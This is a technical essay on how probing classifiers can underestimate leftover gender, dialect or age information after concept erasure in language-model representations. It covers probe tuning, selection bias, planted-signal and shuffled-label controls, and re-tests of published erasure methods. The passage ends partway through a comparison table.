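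Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. Neural probes with two hidden layers of 128 units then scored at chance, but a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine reached about 80%, so gender was still present. When the researchers reduced the dimension of the representations with a kernel method and trained the networks again, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. Akbari and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to "training difficulty". Fitting a support vector machine is a convex problem, with no plateaus or bad local minima, so a kernel probe is a useful check on whether a network has failed to train.

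Accuracy on the probe's own training examples is a less reliable check. Akbari and colleagues argue that if a flexible classifier cannot even overfit its training data, the groups' representations probably overlap. They show the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers falling to near chance as erasure proceeds. They add that finitely many points in a high-dimensional space are unlikely to be so close together that no classifier could overfit them. But a network that has barely trained also has chance-level training accuracy. In the last section's example, a linear probe given 100,000 examples of 768 uninformative numbers each scored about 53.5% on its training data by fitting noise. If a much more flexible network stays at 50% on similar data, its training has probably failed.

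### Which settings to vary

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probes on language models, notes that researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. It also mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends. Similar trends may be enough for comparing layers or models. But an erasure test depends on how far the probe's score is from chance, so a probe that scores a few points too low can lead to a false claim of complete removal.

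*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) found that estimates of the information in a representation rose with the size of the probe. A linear probe gave the lowest estimates, a network with 1,000 hidden units gave higher ones, and fine-tuning gave the highest. It also cautions that a network wide enough to approximate any function may still not converge to the best one. The search should therefore cover the training procedure as well as the probe's size:

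| Setting | How a bad value hides a leak | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Too low: little progress before the run ends. Too high: the weights never settle | Several steps across at least two powers of ten |
| Training length | The run ends during a plateau | Double it until validation accuracy stops rising |
| Penalty or weight decay | Suppresses directions with small variance | Several powers of ten, down to nearly zero |
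| Scaling of the input | Weak directions learn too slowly | Raw, rescaled and whitened |
| Depth and width | Too small to express the rule, or too deep to train easily | One to five hidden layers |
| Kernel width | Every pair of examples looks alike, or none do | Several powers of ten around the typical distance |
| Number of neighbors | The vote is too noisy, or covers too wide an area | From 1 to several hundred |

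Experimenters often overlook the number of neighbors in a nearest-neighbor probe. Suppose that everywhere in the space, 60% of the nearby examples belong to one group and 40% to the other. A probe that copies the label of the nearest example is right 52% of the time, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A probe that takes a majority vote among about 100 neighbors almost always picks the larger group and is right 59.6% of the time.

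The scikit-learn guide suggests an automatic search for the penalty between 0.000001 and 0.1. A search over that range would have found the leak in the last section's ridge example, but a narrower one might have missed it. Akbari and colleagues tried seven kernel settings, varying the support vector machine's penalty parameter only between 1 and 10, and γ, which sets the kernel's width, only between 0.5 and 10.

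If only 5% of the combinations of settings in the search range work, ten random trials have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and 59 trials have a 95% chance. Random trials are usually better than a regular grid when only one or two settings matter, because a grid repeats the same few values of each setting many times.

Neural networks also need restarts from different random weights. Their loss has more than one local minimum, so different starting weights can lead to different validation accuracy, according to scikit-learn's guide to neural networks. If half of all runs get stuck at chance, three runs all fail 12.5% of the time, and five all fail about 3% of the time. If 80% get stuck, three runs all fail about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring the risk below 5%.

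### Choosing the strongest probe without fooling oneself

Since every probe gives a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, the experimenter should report the strongest one. However, the highest of several measured accuracies is biased upward, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so on 1,000 balanced test examples the best of 20 useless probes scores about 53%:

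| Number of useless probes | Best score, 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples | 100,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 53.0% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

If 20 useless probes have independent scores, at least one passes the usual two-standard-error threshold 37% of the time. Real probes trained on the same examples make similar predictions, so their scores are correlated and the bias from picking the best one is smaller, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

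This error makes erasure look worse than it is, but it can still lead to false claims of success. An author who knows about the bias can dismiss a real score of 53% as the luck of the best probe, and nobody can tell from the score whether the author is right. The error also distorts comparisons between erasure methods if the experimenter tests one of them with more probes than another.

The remedy is to choose the probe on validation examples and then score it once on separate test examples. If all 20 probes are useless, the chosen probe's expected test accuracy is 50%. The validation set also has to be large enough to identify a good probe. Suppose one of the 20 has a true accuracy of 52% and the other 19 are useless. The good probe gets the highest validation score only about 30% of the time with 1,000 examples, but 97% of the time with 10,000. With a small validation set, the experimenter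 can therefore train a probe that finds the leak and then discard it.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) selects the probe with the lowest log loss on held-out data, because this gives the tightest lower bound on the information in a representation. An experimenter who reports accuracy should select by accuracy instead. A probe that always gives its preferred group a probability of 0.9 and is right 56% of the time has a log loss of 1.07, which is worse than guessing, even though its accuracy is six points above chance and so reveals leakage.

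### A recent protocol

Simai and colleagues made several of these choices well. Their main probe, the strongest in their search, has five hidden layers of 128 units. It trains for up to 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay of 0.05 and batches of 4,096 examples. They trained each probe three times from different starting weights and took the highest accuracy as the leakage. They used a single probe to measure accuracy on the useful task, such as predicting occupation, so restarts can raise only the measured leakage.

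They note that much of the earlier work on concept erasure used scikit-learn's default network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units, and that a weaker probe "would underestimate residual leakage". They call their own probe "strictly stronger". It can represent more complicated rules, but a larger network doesn't always reach a better fit, and they also train it differently. On 250,000 biographies, scikit-learn's default of 200 examples per batch gives 1,250 weight updates per epoch, or up to 250,000 in 200 epochs. With their batches of 4,096, 200 epochs give about 12,200 updates. The larger batches give less noisy gradients and the learning rate is three times as high, so fewer updates may be enough, but we can't tell from the number of epochs alone. They also don't give the rule for ending a run before 200 epochs.

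As an extra check, Simai and colleagues attacked the erased representations with three other probes: a network with four layers and three restarts, a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine with seven settings, and a nearest-neighbor classifier with two. The table gives each probe's accuracy on the concept:

| Probe | Biographies (gender) | Dial-Mention (dialect) | Dial-Sentiment (dialect) |
|---|---|---|---|
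| Always answering the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On Dial-Mention, the network found 2.8 points of leakage, the support vector machine 5.9, and the nearest-neighbor probe, the simplest of the three, 7.2. An experimenter who used only the network would have reported less than 40% of the leakage that the nearest-neighbor probe found. But the network did best on Dial-Sentiment, where the nearest-neighbor probe scored below the majority share, so no probe was best everywhere. The nearest-neighbor result is a lower bound, because the search covered only two settings.

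Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on the network family. That conclusion is reasonable for their claim to preserve more useful information than other methods at a similar level of leakage, though their table only covers their own method. It is harder to accept for the amount of leakage on Dial-Mention, where their independence test also found remaining dependence. The table highlights the lowest concept accuracy on each dataset, which comes from the weakest attack. The highest accuracy in each column is a better measure of whether dialect is still recoverable.

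### Reporting the best of five seeds

The random seed of a training run sets its starting weights and the order of its examples. Simai and colleagues trained the erasure model with five seeds for each configuration and reported only the seed with the best trade-off. To compare seeds, they subtracted measured leakage from accuracy on the useful task and summed the differences over the points of the trade-off curve.

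The selection rule can favor a seed whose probes happened to do badly. Suppose all five encoders leak equally, and each probe run has a 50% probability of getting stuck at chance level. All three restarts then fail for one encoder in eight on average, and the probability that this happens to at least one of the five encoders is 49%. If the curve has only one point and the encoders are otherwise alike, the rule picks such an encoder. Choosing the best of five seeds therefore undoes much of the protection against unlucky probes that comes from taking the highest of three restarts.

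Ordinary variation has a milder effect. If leakage and task accuracy each vary by about one percentage point between seeds, independently of each other and of true quality, the reported leakage on a curve with a single point will be about 0.8 percentage points too low on average. On a curve with four points, such as the one Simai and colleagues show for BERT's representations of the biographies, the random variation partly averages out and the bias at each point is about 0.4 percentage points. That is still large compared with some of their results. In one sensitivity test, gender accuracy at the chosen setting was 54.67%, only one percentage point above the majority share.

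Selecting a seed can be reasonable. Encoders trained with different seeds can leak different amounts, and a company that trained five would want to release the one that leaks least. It could choose that encoder with one set of probes, then train new probes from new starting weights and publish their score on new test examples. The score will stay low if the encoder really leaks less, and rise if the first probes did poorly by chance. Publishing the average and worst scores across all five seeds would also show how much the choice of seed matters.

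Simai and colleagues report the best of five runs and state that they followed the evaluation protocol of Obliviator, the erasure method that Akbari and colleagues developed. But Akbari and colleagues describe nearly the opposite selection. According to their appendix, they ran each experiment three times (their main text mentions five) and reported the lowest trade-off curve, the worst result for their method. Simai and colleagues applied the best-of-five rule to every method they compared, so it shouldn't favor theirs in the ranking, but it makes all the methods appear closer to complete erasure than they would in a typical run.

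### Matching the effort on both sides

An author who develops an erasure method has a strong reason to tune it but little reason to tune the probe, since a better probe can only make the results look worse. Even without any intent to mislead, the author may spend weeks adjusting the method while leaving the probe at settings copied from an earlier paper.

When an author compares versions of an eraser by a probe's score and keeps the lowest-scoring one, the selection favors representations that the probe handles badly. If 20 versions all leak equally and the probe's true accuracy on each is 53%, the lowest of 20 independent scores on 1,000 validation examples averages about 50%. Scoring the chosen version on new test examples corrects the error due to chance, but it can't reveal a leak that the probe is unable to learn. To detect such a leak, the author needs a different probe or a new search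 of the probe's settings.

Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the vectors of a fine-tuned BERT, using occupation labels to preserve useful information. Reducing gender accuracy from 63% to chance took about 5,600 of the roughly 5,900 seconds of computing time. Their evaluation used the same ten probe runs for every result. As the signal weakens, a probe needs longer training and a wider search, so a fixed budget is least adequate for the representations that seem cleanest.

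Simai and colleagues found that gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% when they trained the eraser for 500 epochs instead of 200, and they chose 500 because it gave the strongest erasure of the lengths they tested. The equivalent test for the probe is to train it for more than 200 epochs and see whether gender accuracy on the same vectors rises. If it does, part of the fall from 60.4% came from the probe's limits.

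An experimenter can match the probe's search to the eraser's by counting runs and computing time. For BERT's representations of the biographies, Simai and colleagues tried four erasure strengths with five seeds each. These 20 runs take about three hours on their GPU, at 549 seconds per 500-epoch run. If a 200-epoch probe run takes no longer than 200 epochs of their eraser, about 220 seconds, then 20 probe settings with three restarts each take less than four hours. A probe search as large as the eraser's is therefore practical, at least for the final version.

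The author should finish tuning the eraser and freeze it before searching for the strongest probe on the erased representations. Probe settings that worked on the original vectors are a poor guide, since almost any probe succeeds there. If the author changes the eraser after a disappointing result, the probe search has to start again, because the new representations may encode the concept differently.

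A plot of the best validation accuracy against the number of probe settings tried shows when to stop searching. If the best accuracy is still rising after 60 settings, there are probably better settings left to find. If it has been flat for the last 40, more trials of the same kind of probe are unlikely to help, though a new kind might. Publishing this plot, with the number of settings tried for the eraser and for the probe, would let readers judge whether the two were compared fairly.

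## Testing the probe with planted signals, shuffled labels and new samples

Even if a probe stays at chance after a thorough search, the experimenter doesn't know how large a leak it could have missed. A probe can also score above chance for reasons that have little to do with the concept, such as recognizing an author from the training set. Experimenters can measure both risks by running the same procedure on data for which they know the right answer.

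### Planting a signal of known strength

To plant a signal, the experimenter gives each erased vector a new label at random, so the vectors contain no information about the new labels. The experimenter then adds a small vector m to the vectors with one label, subtracts it from those with the other, and runs the whole probing procedure with the same split, search over settings and rule for declaring a leak. Repeating this with new labels and directions, at several strengths, shows how often the procedure finds a signal of each strength. Its detection limit is the smallest strength that it finds in, say, 80% of runs.

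The planted signal should use random labels because the erased representations may still contain information about the real ones. A signal planted using the real labels would add to that information or partly cancel it, so its true strength would be unknown. The signal should be added after erasure, because adding it earlier would test the eraser as well as the probe.

The earlier Gaussian setting, with 768 independent numbers of variance 1, makes a convenient example. Suppose a mean-difference probe has 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and the experimenter declares a leak if accuracy is at least two standard errors above 50%, which is 53.2%. The sample-size formula gives the probe's true accuracy for each strength s, the length of the shift:

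| Planted strength, s | Best possible accuracy | Probe's true accuracy | Runs that detect the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 52.0% | 50.4% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 54.0% | 51.4% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 56.0% | 52.8% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 57.9% | 54.7% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 99% |

The detection limit is just under s = 0.2, where the best possible accuracy is 57.8%. If this procedure finds nothing, the experimenter can rule out a leak of this shape larger than about eight points, but not a smaller one. This conclusion is much weaker than one might expect from the test set's standard error of 1.6 points. The procedure would miss a leak with a best possible accuracy of 54% about seven times in eight.

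More data lowers the limit:

| Training examples | Test examples | Detection limit, s | Best possible accuracy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 62.7% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 54.1% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 52.5% |

Real vectors don't follow the formula exactly, so the experimenter has to count how often the probe detects the planted signal in actual runs. The components of real vectors are also correlated, which makes s harder to measure. Comparing the shift only with the variation along its own direction underestimates s, which makes the detection limit look better than it is.

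The 80% figure is an estimate, with a standard error of about nine percentage points for 20 runs at one strength. Testing five strengths with 20 runs each requires 100 complete probe searches, and each search takes nearly four hours with 20 settings and three restarts, as in the last section. A faster option is to plant only the smallest leak that would matter in practice, which takes about three days for 20 runs. If all 20 runs detect it, the true detection rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence.

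### Published detection limits

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether 15 measurements of a small network's internals could pick out, from separately trained networks, saved states that would respond alike to a change in training. The measurements appeared to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of control runs, in which Truong had swapped part of the measurements between networks, did as well or better. Truong then added a known signal to the measurements and reran the whole analysis at several signal strengths. When the signal was half as large as the measurements' unexplained variation, about 20% of the controls still did as well, and when it was equally large, under 2% did.

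The real measurements contained about an eighth of the signal at that threshold. Truong concludes that if the true signal was at least as large as the threshold, the failure is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test. Truong makes no claim about weaker signals.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculated a detection limit for probes that look for demographic information in language models, in a setting where only some sentences mention a group and the rest are neutral. The limit is the smallest share of informative sentences that a test can detect with a chosen power, and they recommend reporting a null result below it as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased". On synthetic data, real probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the calculated share, because the calculation assumes an ideal probe and a real one has to learn from a sample. Relying on the calculation alone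 would therefore overstate the test's sensitivity.

Hai and Li's detection threshold holds only for tests based on AUROC, though they present it as a limit on any audit. With 300 sentences and very distinct groups, they put it at 5% to 6%, or at least 15 informative sentences. In the language models they tested, the groups' centers were at least eight standard deviations apart, so an ideal probe would give these 15 sentences extreme scores, all on the correct side. By chance, all 15 would fall on the correct side about once in 33,000 tries. AUROC misses this pattern because it also counts the 285 neutral sentences, but a test of only the extreme scores would find it. The detection limit therefore depends on the test statistic as well as the probe and the data.

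### Leaks of a different shape

A planted signal only tests for leaks that resemble it. Truong's planted signal was linear, and Truong warns that the test doesn't cover nonlinear signals. In the same way, a linear probe might reliably find a shift of s = 0.2 and completely miss an exclusive-or pattern. Planting several kinds of signal can expose different weaknesses:

| Planted signal | Weakness it can expose |
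|---|---|
| Small shift spread over many numbers | Too few training examples |
| Shift in a direction with very small variance | Too strong a penalty, or too short a run |
| Exclusive-or pattern in two directions | Too simple a probe |
| Strong signal in 4% of the examples | A score that averages the signal away |

To plant the exclusive-or pattern, the experimenter shifts each vector by the same amount along two directions. For one label, both shifts are positive or both are negative, with equal probability. For the other label, one shift is positive and the other is negative.

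Planted signals can't cover every shape a leak might take. An eraser trained against one kind of probe removes what that probe can find, so any remaining leak is likely to have a shape that this kind of probe misses. A detection limit measured with shapes the probe finds easily is then too optimistic.

Simulated vectors are a poor substitute for real erased ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) developed a probe-based test for whether a language model had seen benchmark questions during training, and used two simulators to check the test's false-alarm rate. On real models, a correction that the test estimates from the data varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the noise the test allowed for. Accounting for this raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun found that the simulators did not reveal the problem because their measure of the surface differences between texts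 was much cleaner than the one real data gave.

If the procedure misses even a strong planted signal, it is faulty, and its chance-level score on the real concept is not evidence of erasure. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an instrument measured how much of a given direction lies within a set of directions related to morality in a language model. At one position in the text, moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score at that position is therefore no evidence that a direction is unrelated to morality.

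### Shuffled labels

To check for false recovery, the experimenter shuffles the concept labels and sees how often the procedure still reports a leak. Ramdas and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. The experimenter can keep the trained classifier and shuffle only the test labels, which tests whether that classifier beats chance. The experimenter can also shuffle all the labels and train a new classifier each time, which tests whether the procedure can learn a classifier that beats chance.

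Refitting the probe to shuffled labels is a better check on a probing procedure than keeping the fitted probe fixed and resampling the examples, because refitting includes variation from training. Braun compared the two tests with nothing to detect and a target false alarm rate of 5%. The rate was 3% to 9% with the fixed probe and 2% to 2.5% with the refitted one. The experimenter should also repeat the search over settings for each shuffle, since choosing the best of many probes can give a score above chance by luck.

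Hai and Li ran their complete procedure on pure noise and found a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of it. They had evaluated each probe with five random seeds that split the same sample differently, and treated the results as five independent measurements. The false-alarm rate was 22% to 32% instead of 5%. Using the standard error of a single measurement reduced it to between 7% and 11%, which was still too high because the probes in cross-validation share training data. They then multiplied the standard error by 1.4, which reduced the rate to between 2% and 4%.

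The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of B shuffled runs does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a test needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles to test probes of what a network has computed about a sequence of symbols. Ten was enough there, since on one task the real probes were almost 100% accurate and the shuffled ones averaged within 0.2 points of 50%, but it would be too few for a probe with 53% accuracy.

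### Many examples from the same author

When several examples come from one person, shuffling the labels one example at a time can fail to reveal that a probe is recognizing people rather than the concept. Elazar and Goldberg's tweets with gender and age labels came from 436 users, so the 170,000 tweets in their training and development sets average about 390 per user. A random split would put nearly every user in both sets, and Elazar and Goldberg do not mention keeping each user's tweets in one set. If the representation reveals who wrote a tweet, a probe can learn that a certain writer is a woman and use this to classify her other tweets without learning anything about gender in general.

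A control from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) can be adapted to detect whether a gender probe is recognizing the authors of tweets. That study of grammar gave each word the same random label wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by learning the individual words. For tweets, the experimenter gives each author a random gender label and trains the probe on some of each author's tweets. If the probe scores above 50% on the rest, it is recognizing authors.

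Putting all of an author's tweets on one side of the split prevents this. The accuracy for random genders then averages 50%, but it varies more than it would if the outcomes were independent, because the probe tends to get tweets by the same person right or wrong together. With k tweets per author and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. If a test set has 10,000 tweets from 40 authors and ρ is only 0.02, the standard error rises from 0.5 to 1.2 points, so an accuracy of 53.7% is three standard errors above chance instead of seven.

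A detection limit can be too low if it treats related examples as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the test behind one of its null results could have detected an effect of 0.335 standard deviations, but notes that the true limit is larger because its 195 probe examples came from only 75 prompts. If examples from the same prompt were completely redundant, the limit would be about 0.54.

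### The 2018 Twitter study on new samples

Barrett and colleagues, a group that includes Elazar, reran the 2018 study for gender and age in 2019. They used the mention task and set aside 10,000 tweets for testing, whose authors did not appear in the training data. They trained encoders with and without an adversary, fitted fresh probes, and also tested these probes on other collections of text without retraining them:

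| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, after adversarial training | Gender, no adversary | Gender, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Same tweets, shuffled labels | 50.1% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
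| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

After adversarial training, the probes were still 3.5 and 3.7 points above chance on held-out authors, so recognizing authors can't explain all of the leakage. On most of the other collections, accuracy was close to 50%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned correlations specific to one sample, and that the 2018 evaluation method could not show leakage beyond that sample.

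The original probes had scored higher, at 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that their smaller training set might explain the difference. Their set was only 12,000 tweets smaller, or about 7.5%, which in the Gaussian setting would lower the scores by roughly 0.15 points. The held-out authors or ordinary variation between training runs are more likely causes. When Barrett and colleagues trained ten probes for age on random halves of the data, the standard deviation of the leakage after adversarial training was about 2.4 points.

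The result for shuffled labels is uninformative because Barrett and colleagues trained the probe on the real labels and shuffled only the test labels. Any probe agrees with randomly shuffled balanced labels about half the time. Barrett and colleagues interpret the result as showing that their models are not too expressive, but testing this would require training probes on shuffled labels.

There is some evidence that the gender leakage did transfer. On the 100 new authors, the probe kept 2.6 of its 3.7 points above chance. That is more than 11 standard errors on 49,600 tweets, if the tweets are independent. Barrett and colleagues did not mark this result as significant, although they did mark an accuracy of 50.7% on 6,400 tweets, which is about one standard error above chance. They judged significance on subsamples of the test sets, which may explain the discrepancy. The 2.6 points could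 still be luck if the probe's errors on tweets by the same author had a correlation of about 0.06.

The transfer results are hard to interpret mainly because the age probe transferred poorly even when the model was trained without an adversary. In that case, it scored 67.9% on held-out authors, but 50.3% to 51.0% on blogs, reviews and other social media. Barrett and colleagues infer that the representations were not biased in a general way, but the transfer test may instead be too insensitive. A similar result after adversarial training is therefore no evidence that the adversary worked.

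Barrett and colleagues write that their results don't show whether adversarial training is a good or poor method. They call the results "orthogonal" to Elazar and Goldberg's main claim in 2018, that adversarial training can't always remove a concept. They also did not retest race, for which the 2018 evidence is strongest. Elazar and Goldberg's race probe did better on new tweets, and those came from a corpus with 2.8 million users, so the probe probably didn't succeed by recognizing a few hundred authors. The race labels are a limitation, because they were inferred partly from the words in the tweets.

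### When a correlation holds in only one sample

Whether a sample-specific correlation counts as leakage depends on what the experimenter has claimed. Under Elazar and Goldberg's definition, leakage occurs whenever a probe beats chance on unseen examples from the same source. Barrett and colleagues distinguish correlations that hold in most contexts, those that hold only in a particular sample or domain, and those that arise by chance in a finite dataset. Chance correlations don't help predict the concept for new people, and a test on new authors normally exposes them.

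Domain-specific correlations are harder to dismiss. Barrett and colleagues give the example of the word *bling*, which might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of movies. Suppose the word's presence or absence predicts age with 60% accuracy in each domain, but in opposite directions. A probe trained on accessories would score 60% on accessories and 40% on movies, while a new probe trained on movies would score 60% on movies. Age is predictable at ten points above chance in both domains, but a transfer test would miss this unless the experimenter also looked for scores below chance.

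A failed transfer therefore shows only that one rule doesn't work elsewhere, and another rule still might. To find out whether the encoder leaks age in blogs, the experimenter should train a fresh probe on some blog authors and test it on others. Barrett and colleagues report no such test. Their results are more relevant to an attacker who has labels for one population and wants to predict the concept in another. A company that releases vectors for its own users faces a different risk, because an attacker who knows some users' ages can exploit correlations found only in that release.

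A probe may also use features that are only correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns linear classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose the nearest woman has a value of 1 on a gender feature and 0.5 on an occupation feature, and the nearest man has −1 and −0.5. A classifier that uses only gender has a margin of 1, while one that gives occupation half the weight of gender has a margin of 1.12. Maximizing the margin therefore produces a classifier that also uses occupation.

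A probe can beat chance even after every feature caused by the concept is gone, because other features can correlate with the concept. If 80% of women in a dataset have one occupation and 80% of men have another, a representation that preserves occupation allows 80% accuracy on gender. This counts as leakage if the goal is to make gender unrecoverable, since an attacker can use it. Testing whether gender was removed while occupation was kept requires measuring what the probe recovers beyond occupation, for example by balancing gender within each occupation. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their datasets this way, so the task itself can't explain their probes' scores, though other correlated features might.

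Kumar and colleagues also object that a concept can be present in a representation without the model using it, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model's decisions depend on gender. They measured the model's accuracy on examples that go against the usual correlation between the task and the concept, and compared it with the accuracy of a model trained not to use the concept. They tested adversarial removal this way on Twitter data with gender and race labels, including the collection that Barrett and colleagues had reexamined for gender. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the model's reliance on either concept compared with ordinary training. The results support the 2018 warning about adversarial removal, although Kumar and colleagues reject using a probe to establish it.

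## Published erasure results tested again with stronger probes

Several erasure methods seemed to remove concepts more completely in the papers that introduced them than in later tests, sometimes by more than ten points. A stronger probe is only one possible reason for the gap. The later researchers also often retrained the methods with different data or settings, and all of them were proposing methods of their own.

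### Adversarial methods on census data

Balunović and colleagues began with an artificial task that has a known perfect solution. Each example is a pair of numbers. In one group the pairs cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and in the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), so the sign of the second number identifies the group 99.9% of the time. The task is to tell whether the two numbers have the same sign. An encoder that is given the group can hide it completely by reversing both signs in the second group. The two groups then look identical, and the sign of the first number still gives the answer to the task. Balunović and colleagues trained an encoder against an adversary 100 times with different random seeds, but training was unstable and rarely hid the group, despite the simple solution.

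They then tested three published methods on Adult, a dataset of 1994 census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the concept to erase is sex. LAFTR is the method Madras and colleagues proposed, MaxEnt-ARL is a 2019 method that trains the encoder to keep its adversary uncertain, and Adversarial Forgetting dates from 2020. The accuracies for predicting sex weight men and women equally, so chance is 50%, although one sex makes up 67% of the test records.

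| Method | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on sex, networks like the training adversary | Accuracy on sex, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows (their own) | 84.43% | – | 59.56% |

For LAFTR, the stronger attack was a larger network, with three layers of 200 units instead of one layer of 8. For the other two methods, it was simple preprocessing from an earlier paper by Gupta and colleagues, whose results this experiment essentially reproduced. Preprocessing raised the MaxEnt-ARL result from exactly chance to 85%. We would expect this if the encoder had kept the information about sex but shrunk it so much that an ordinary probe learns it too slowly. The same thing happened in the ridge regression example, where rescaling the inputs recovered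 the leak.

Each row compares attacks on the same representations, so the whole increase comes from the attack. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because Balunović and colleagues tested each rival at one setting, and only on Adult, while they ran their own method on five datasets with a range of settings. LAFTR's 72% in the weaker test was already too high to support a claim of complete erasure at that setting. Of the three methods, the weaker test would have led to a false claim only for MaxEnt-ARL.

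### What AdS, FaRM and KRaM reported

Later comparisons on text mostly use three methods from overlapping groups of researchers. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdS. This method fine-tunes BERT on a task while a small extra network, the scrubber, turns BERT's output into a representation that makes an adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible during training. The researchers proved that the method leaks nothing if training converges and the adversary reaches optimal accuracy, but the adversary in their experiments was a single layer. They also tried penalizing the scrubber when the adversary was correct. For concepts with two values, the scrubber then learned to make the adversary predict the opposite value, which left the concept recoverable, so they dropped the penalty in those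 cases.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested AdS with a fresh probe, scikit-learn's neural network with default settings, and reported F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions for a group that are correct with the share of that group it finds, and the reported scores appear to be averages across groups. With two groups of any size, a classifier that ignores the representation can expect an average F1 of at most 50%. The probe scored 57.1% for gender on the biographies and 58.2% for race on tweets with sentiment labels, so the representations still contained information about both concepts. The researchers nevertheless described the scores as near random.

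One of their best results looks like it came from a probe that learned nothing, which would not prove that the concept is gone. On Funpedia, a dialogue dataset with three gender labels, the F1 fell to 29.8%, below the 33.3% they list for random guessing. A probe that always predicts the most common label would score 29.8% if that label covered 81% of the examples. The published precision and recall also fit this explanation if their columns are swapped.

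Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, replaced the adversary with a formula. Their method, FaRM, estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors at a fixed precision ε. For vectors with a single number z, the estimate per vector is

½ · log₂(1 + average of z² / ε²)

When FaRM fine-tunes a model, it computes the estimate once for all the vectors and once within each group, and penalizes the difference. The penalty is zero when both groups spread out in the same way, but the formula ignores signs. If every woman's representation is +1 and every man's is −1, the average of z² is 1 in each group and overall, so the penalty is zero although gender is perfectly recoverable. The same happens in any number of dimensions if one group's vectors are the negatives of the other's. FaRM's training doesn't seem to end in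 this state, since even a linear probe would detect it, but a low penalty doesn't prove erasure. The evidence has to come from probes, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also used scikit-learn's network.

The third method, KRaM, comes from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023). It extends the same idea with kernels, so it can also erase concepts that vary continuously.

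The AdS and FaRM papers also report minimum description length. To compute it, the experimenter trains the probe on the first 0.1% of the examples, uses its predictions to encode the labels of the next block, then retrains it on all the examples so far and repeats the process with the following block. The total code is short if the probe learns the concept quickly, so both papers treat a long code as a sign of erasure. But guessing takes only one bit per label, or 257,000 bits for the 257,000 training biographies, and the codes after erasure were about 449,500 bits long for AdS and 460,300 for FaRM. The probes did much worse than guessing because they often assigned high probability to the wrong labels. Codes this long partly reflect how badly the probe overfits, and a probe that overfits this much is a weak test for faint traces of the concept.

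### The Obliviator tests

Akbari and colleagues tested five earlier methods, including these three, alongside their own method, Obliviator. They took the highest accuracy across three runs of a two-hidden-layer network and seven settings of a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine. The table shows how many percentage points above chance the probes scored in the original papers, and how far above chance they scored in the later tests on the earlier method that leaked least.

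| Representations and concept | AdS, original probe | FaRM, original probe | KRaM, original probe | Best earlier method, Akbari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, fine-tuned BERT, gender | 7.1 | 7.4 | – | 14 |
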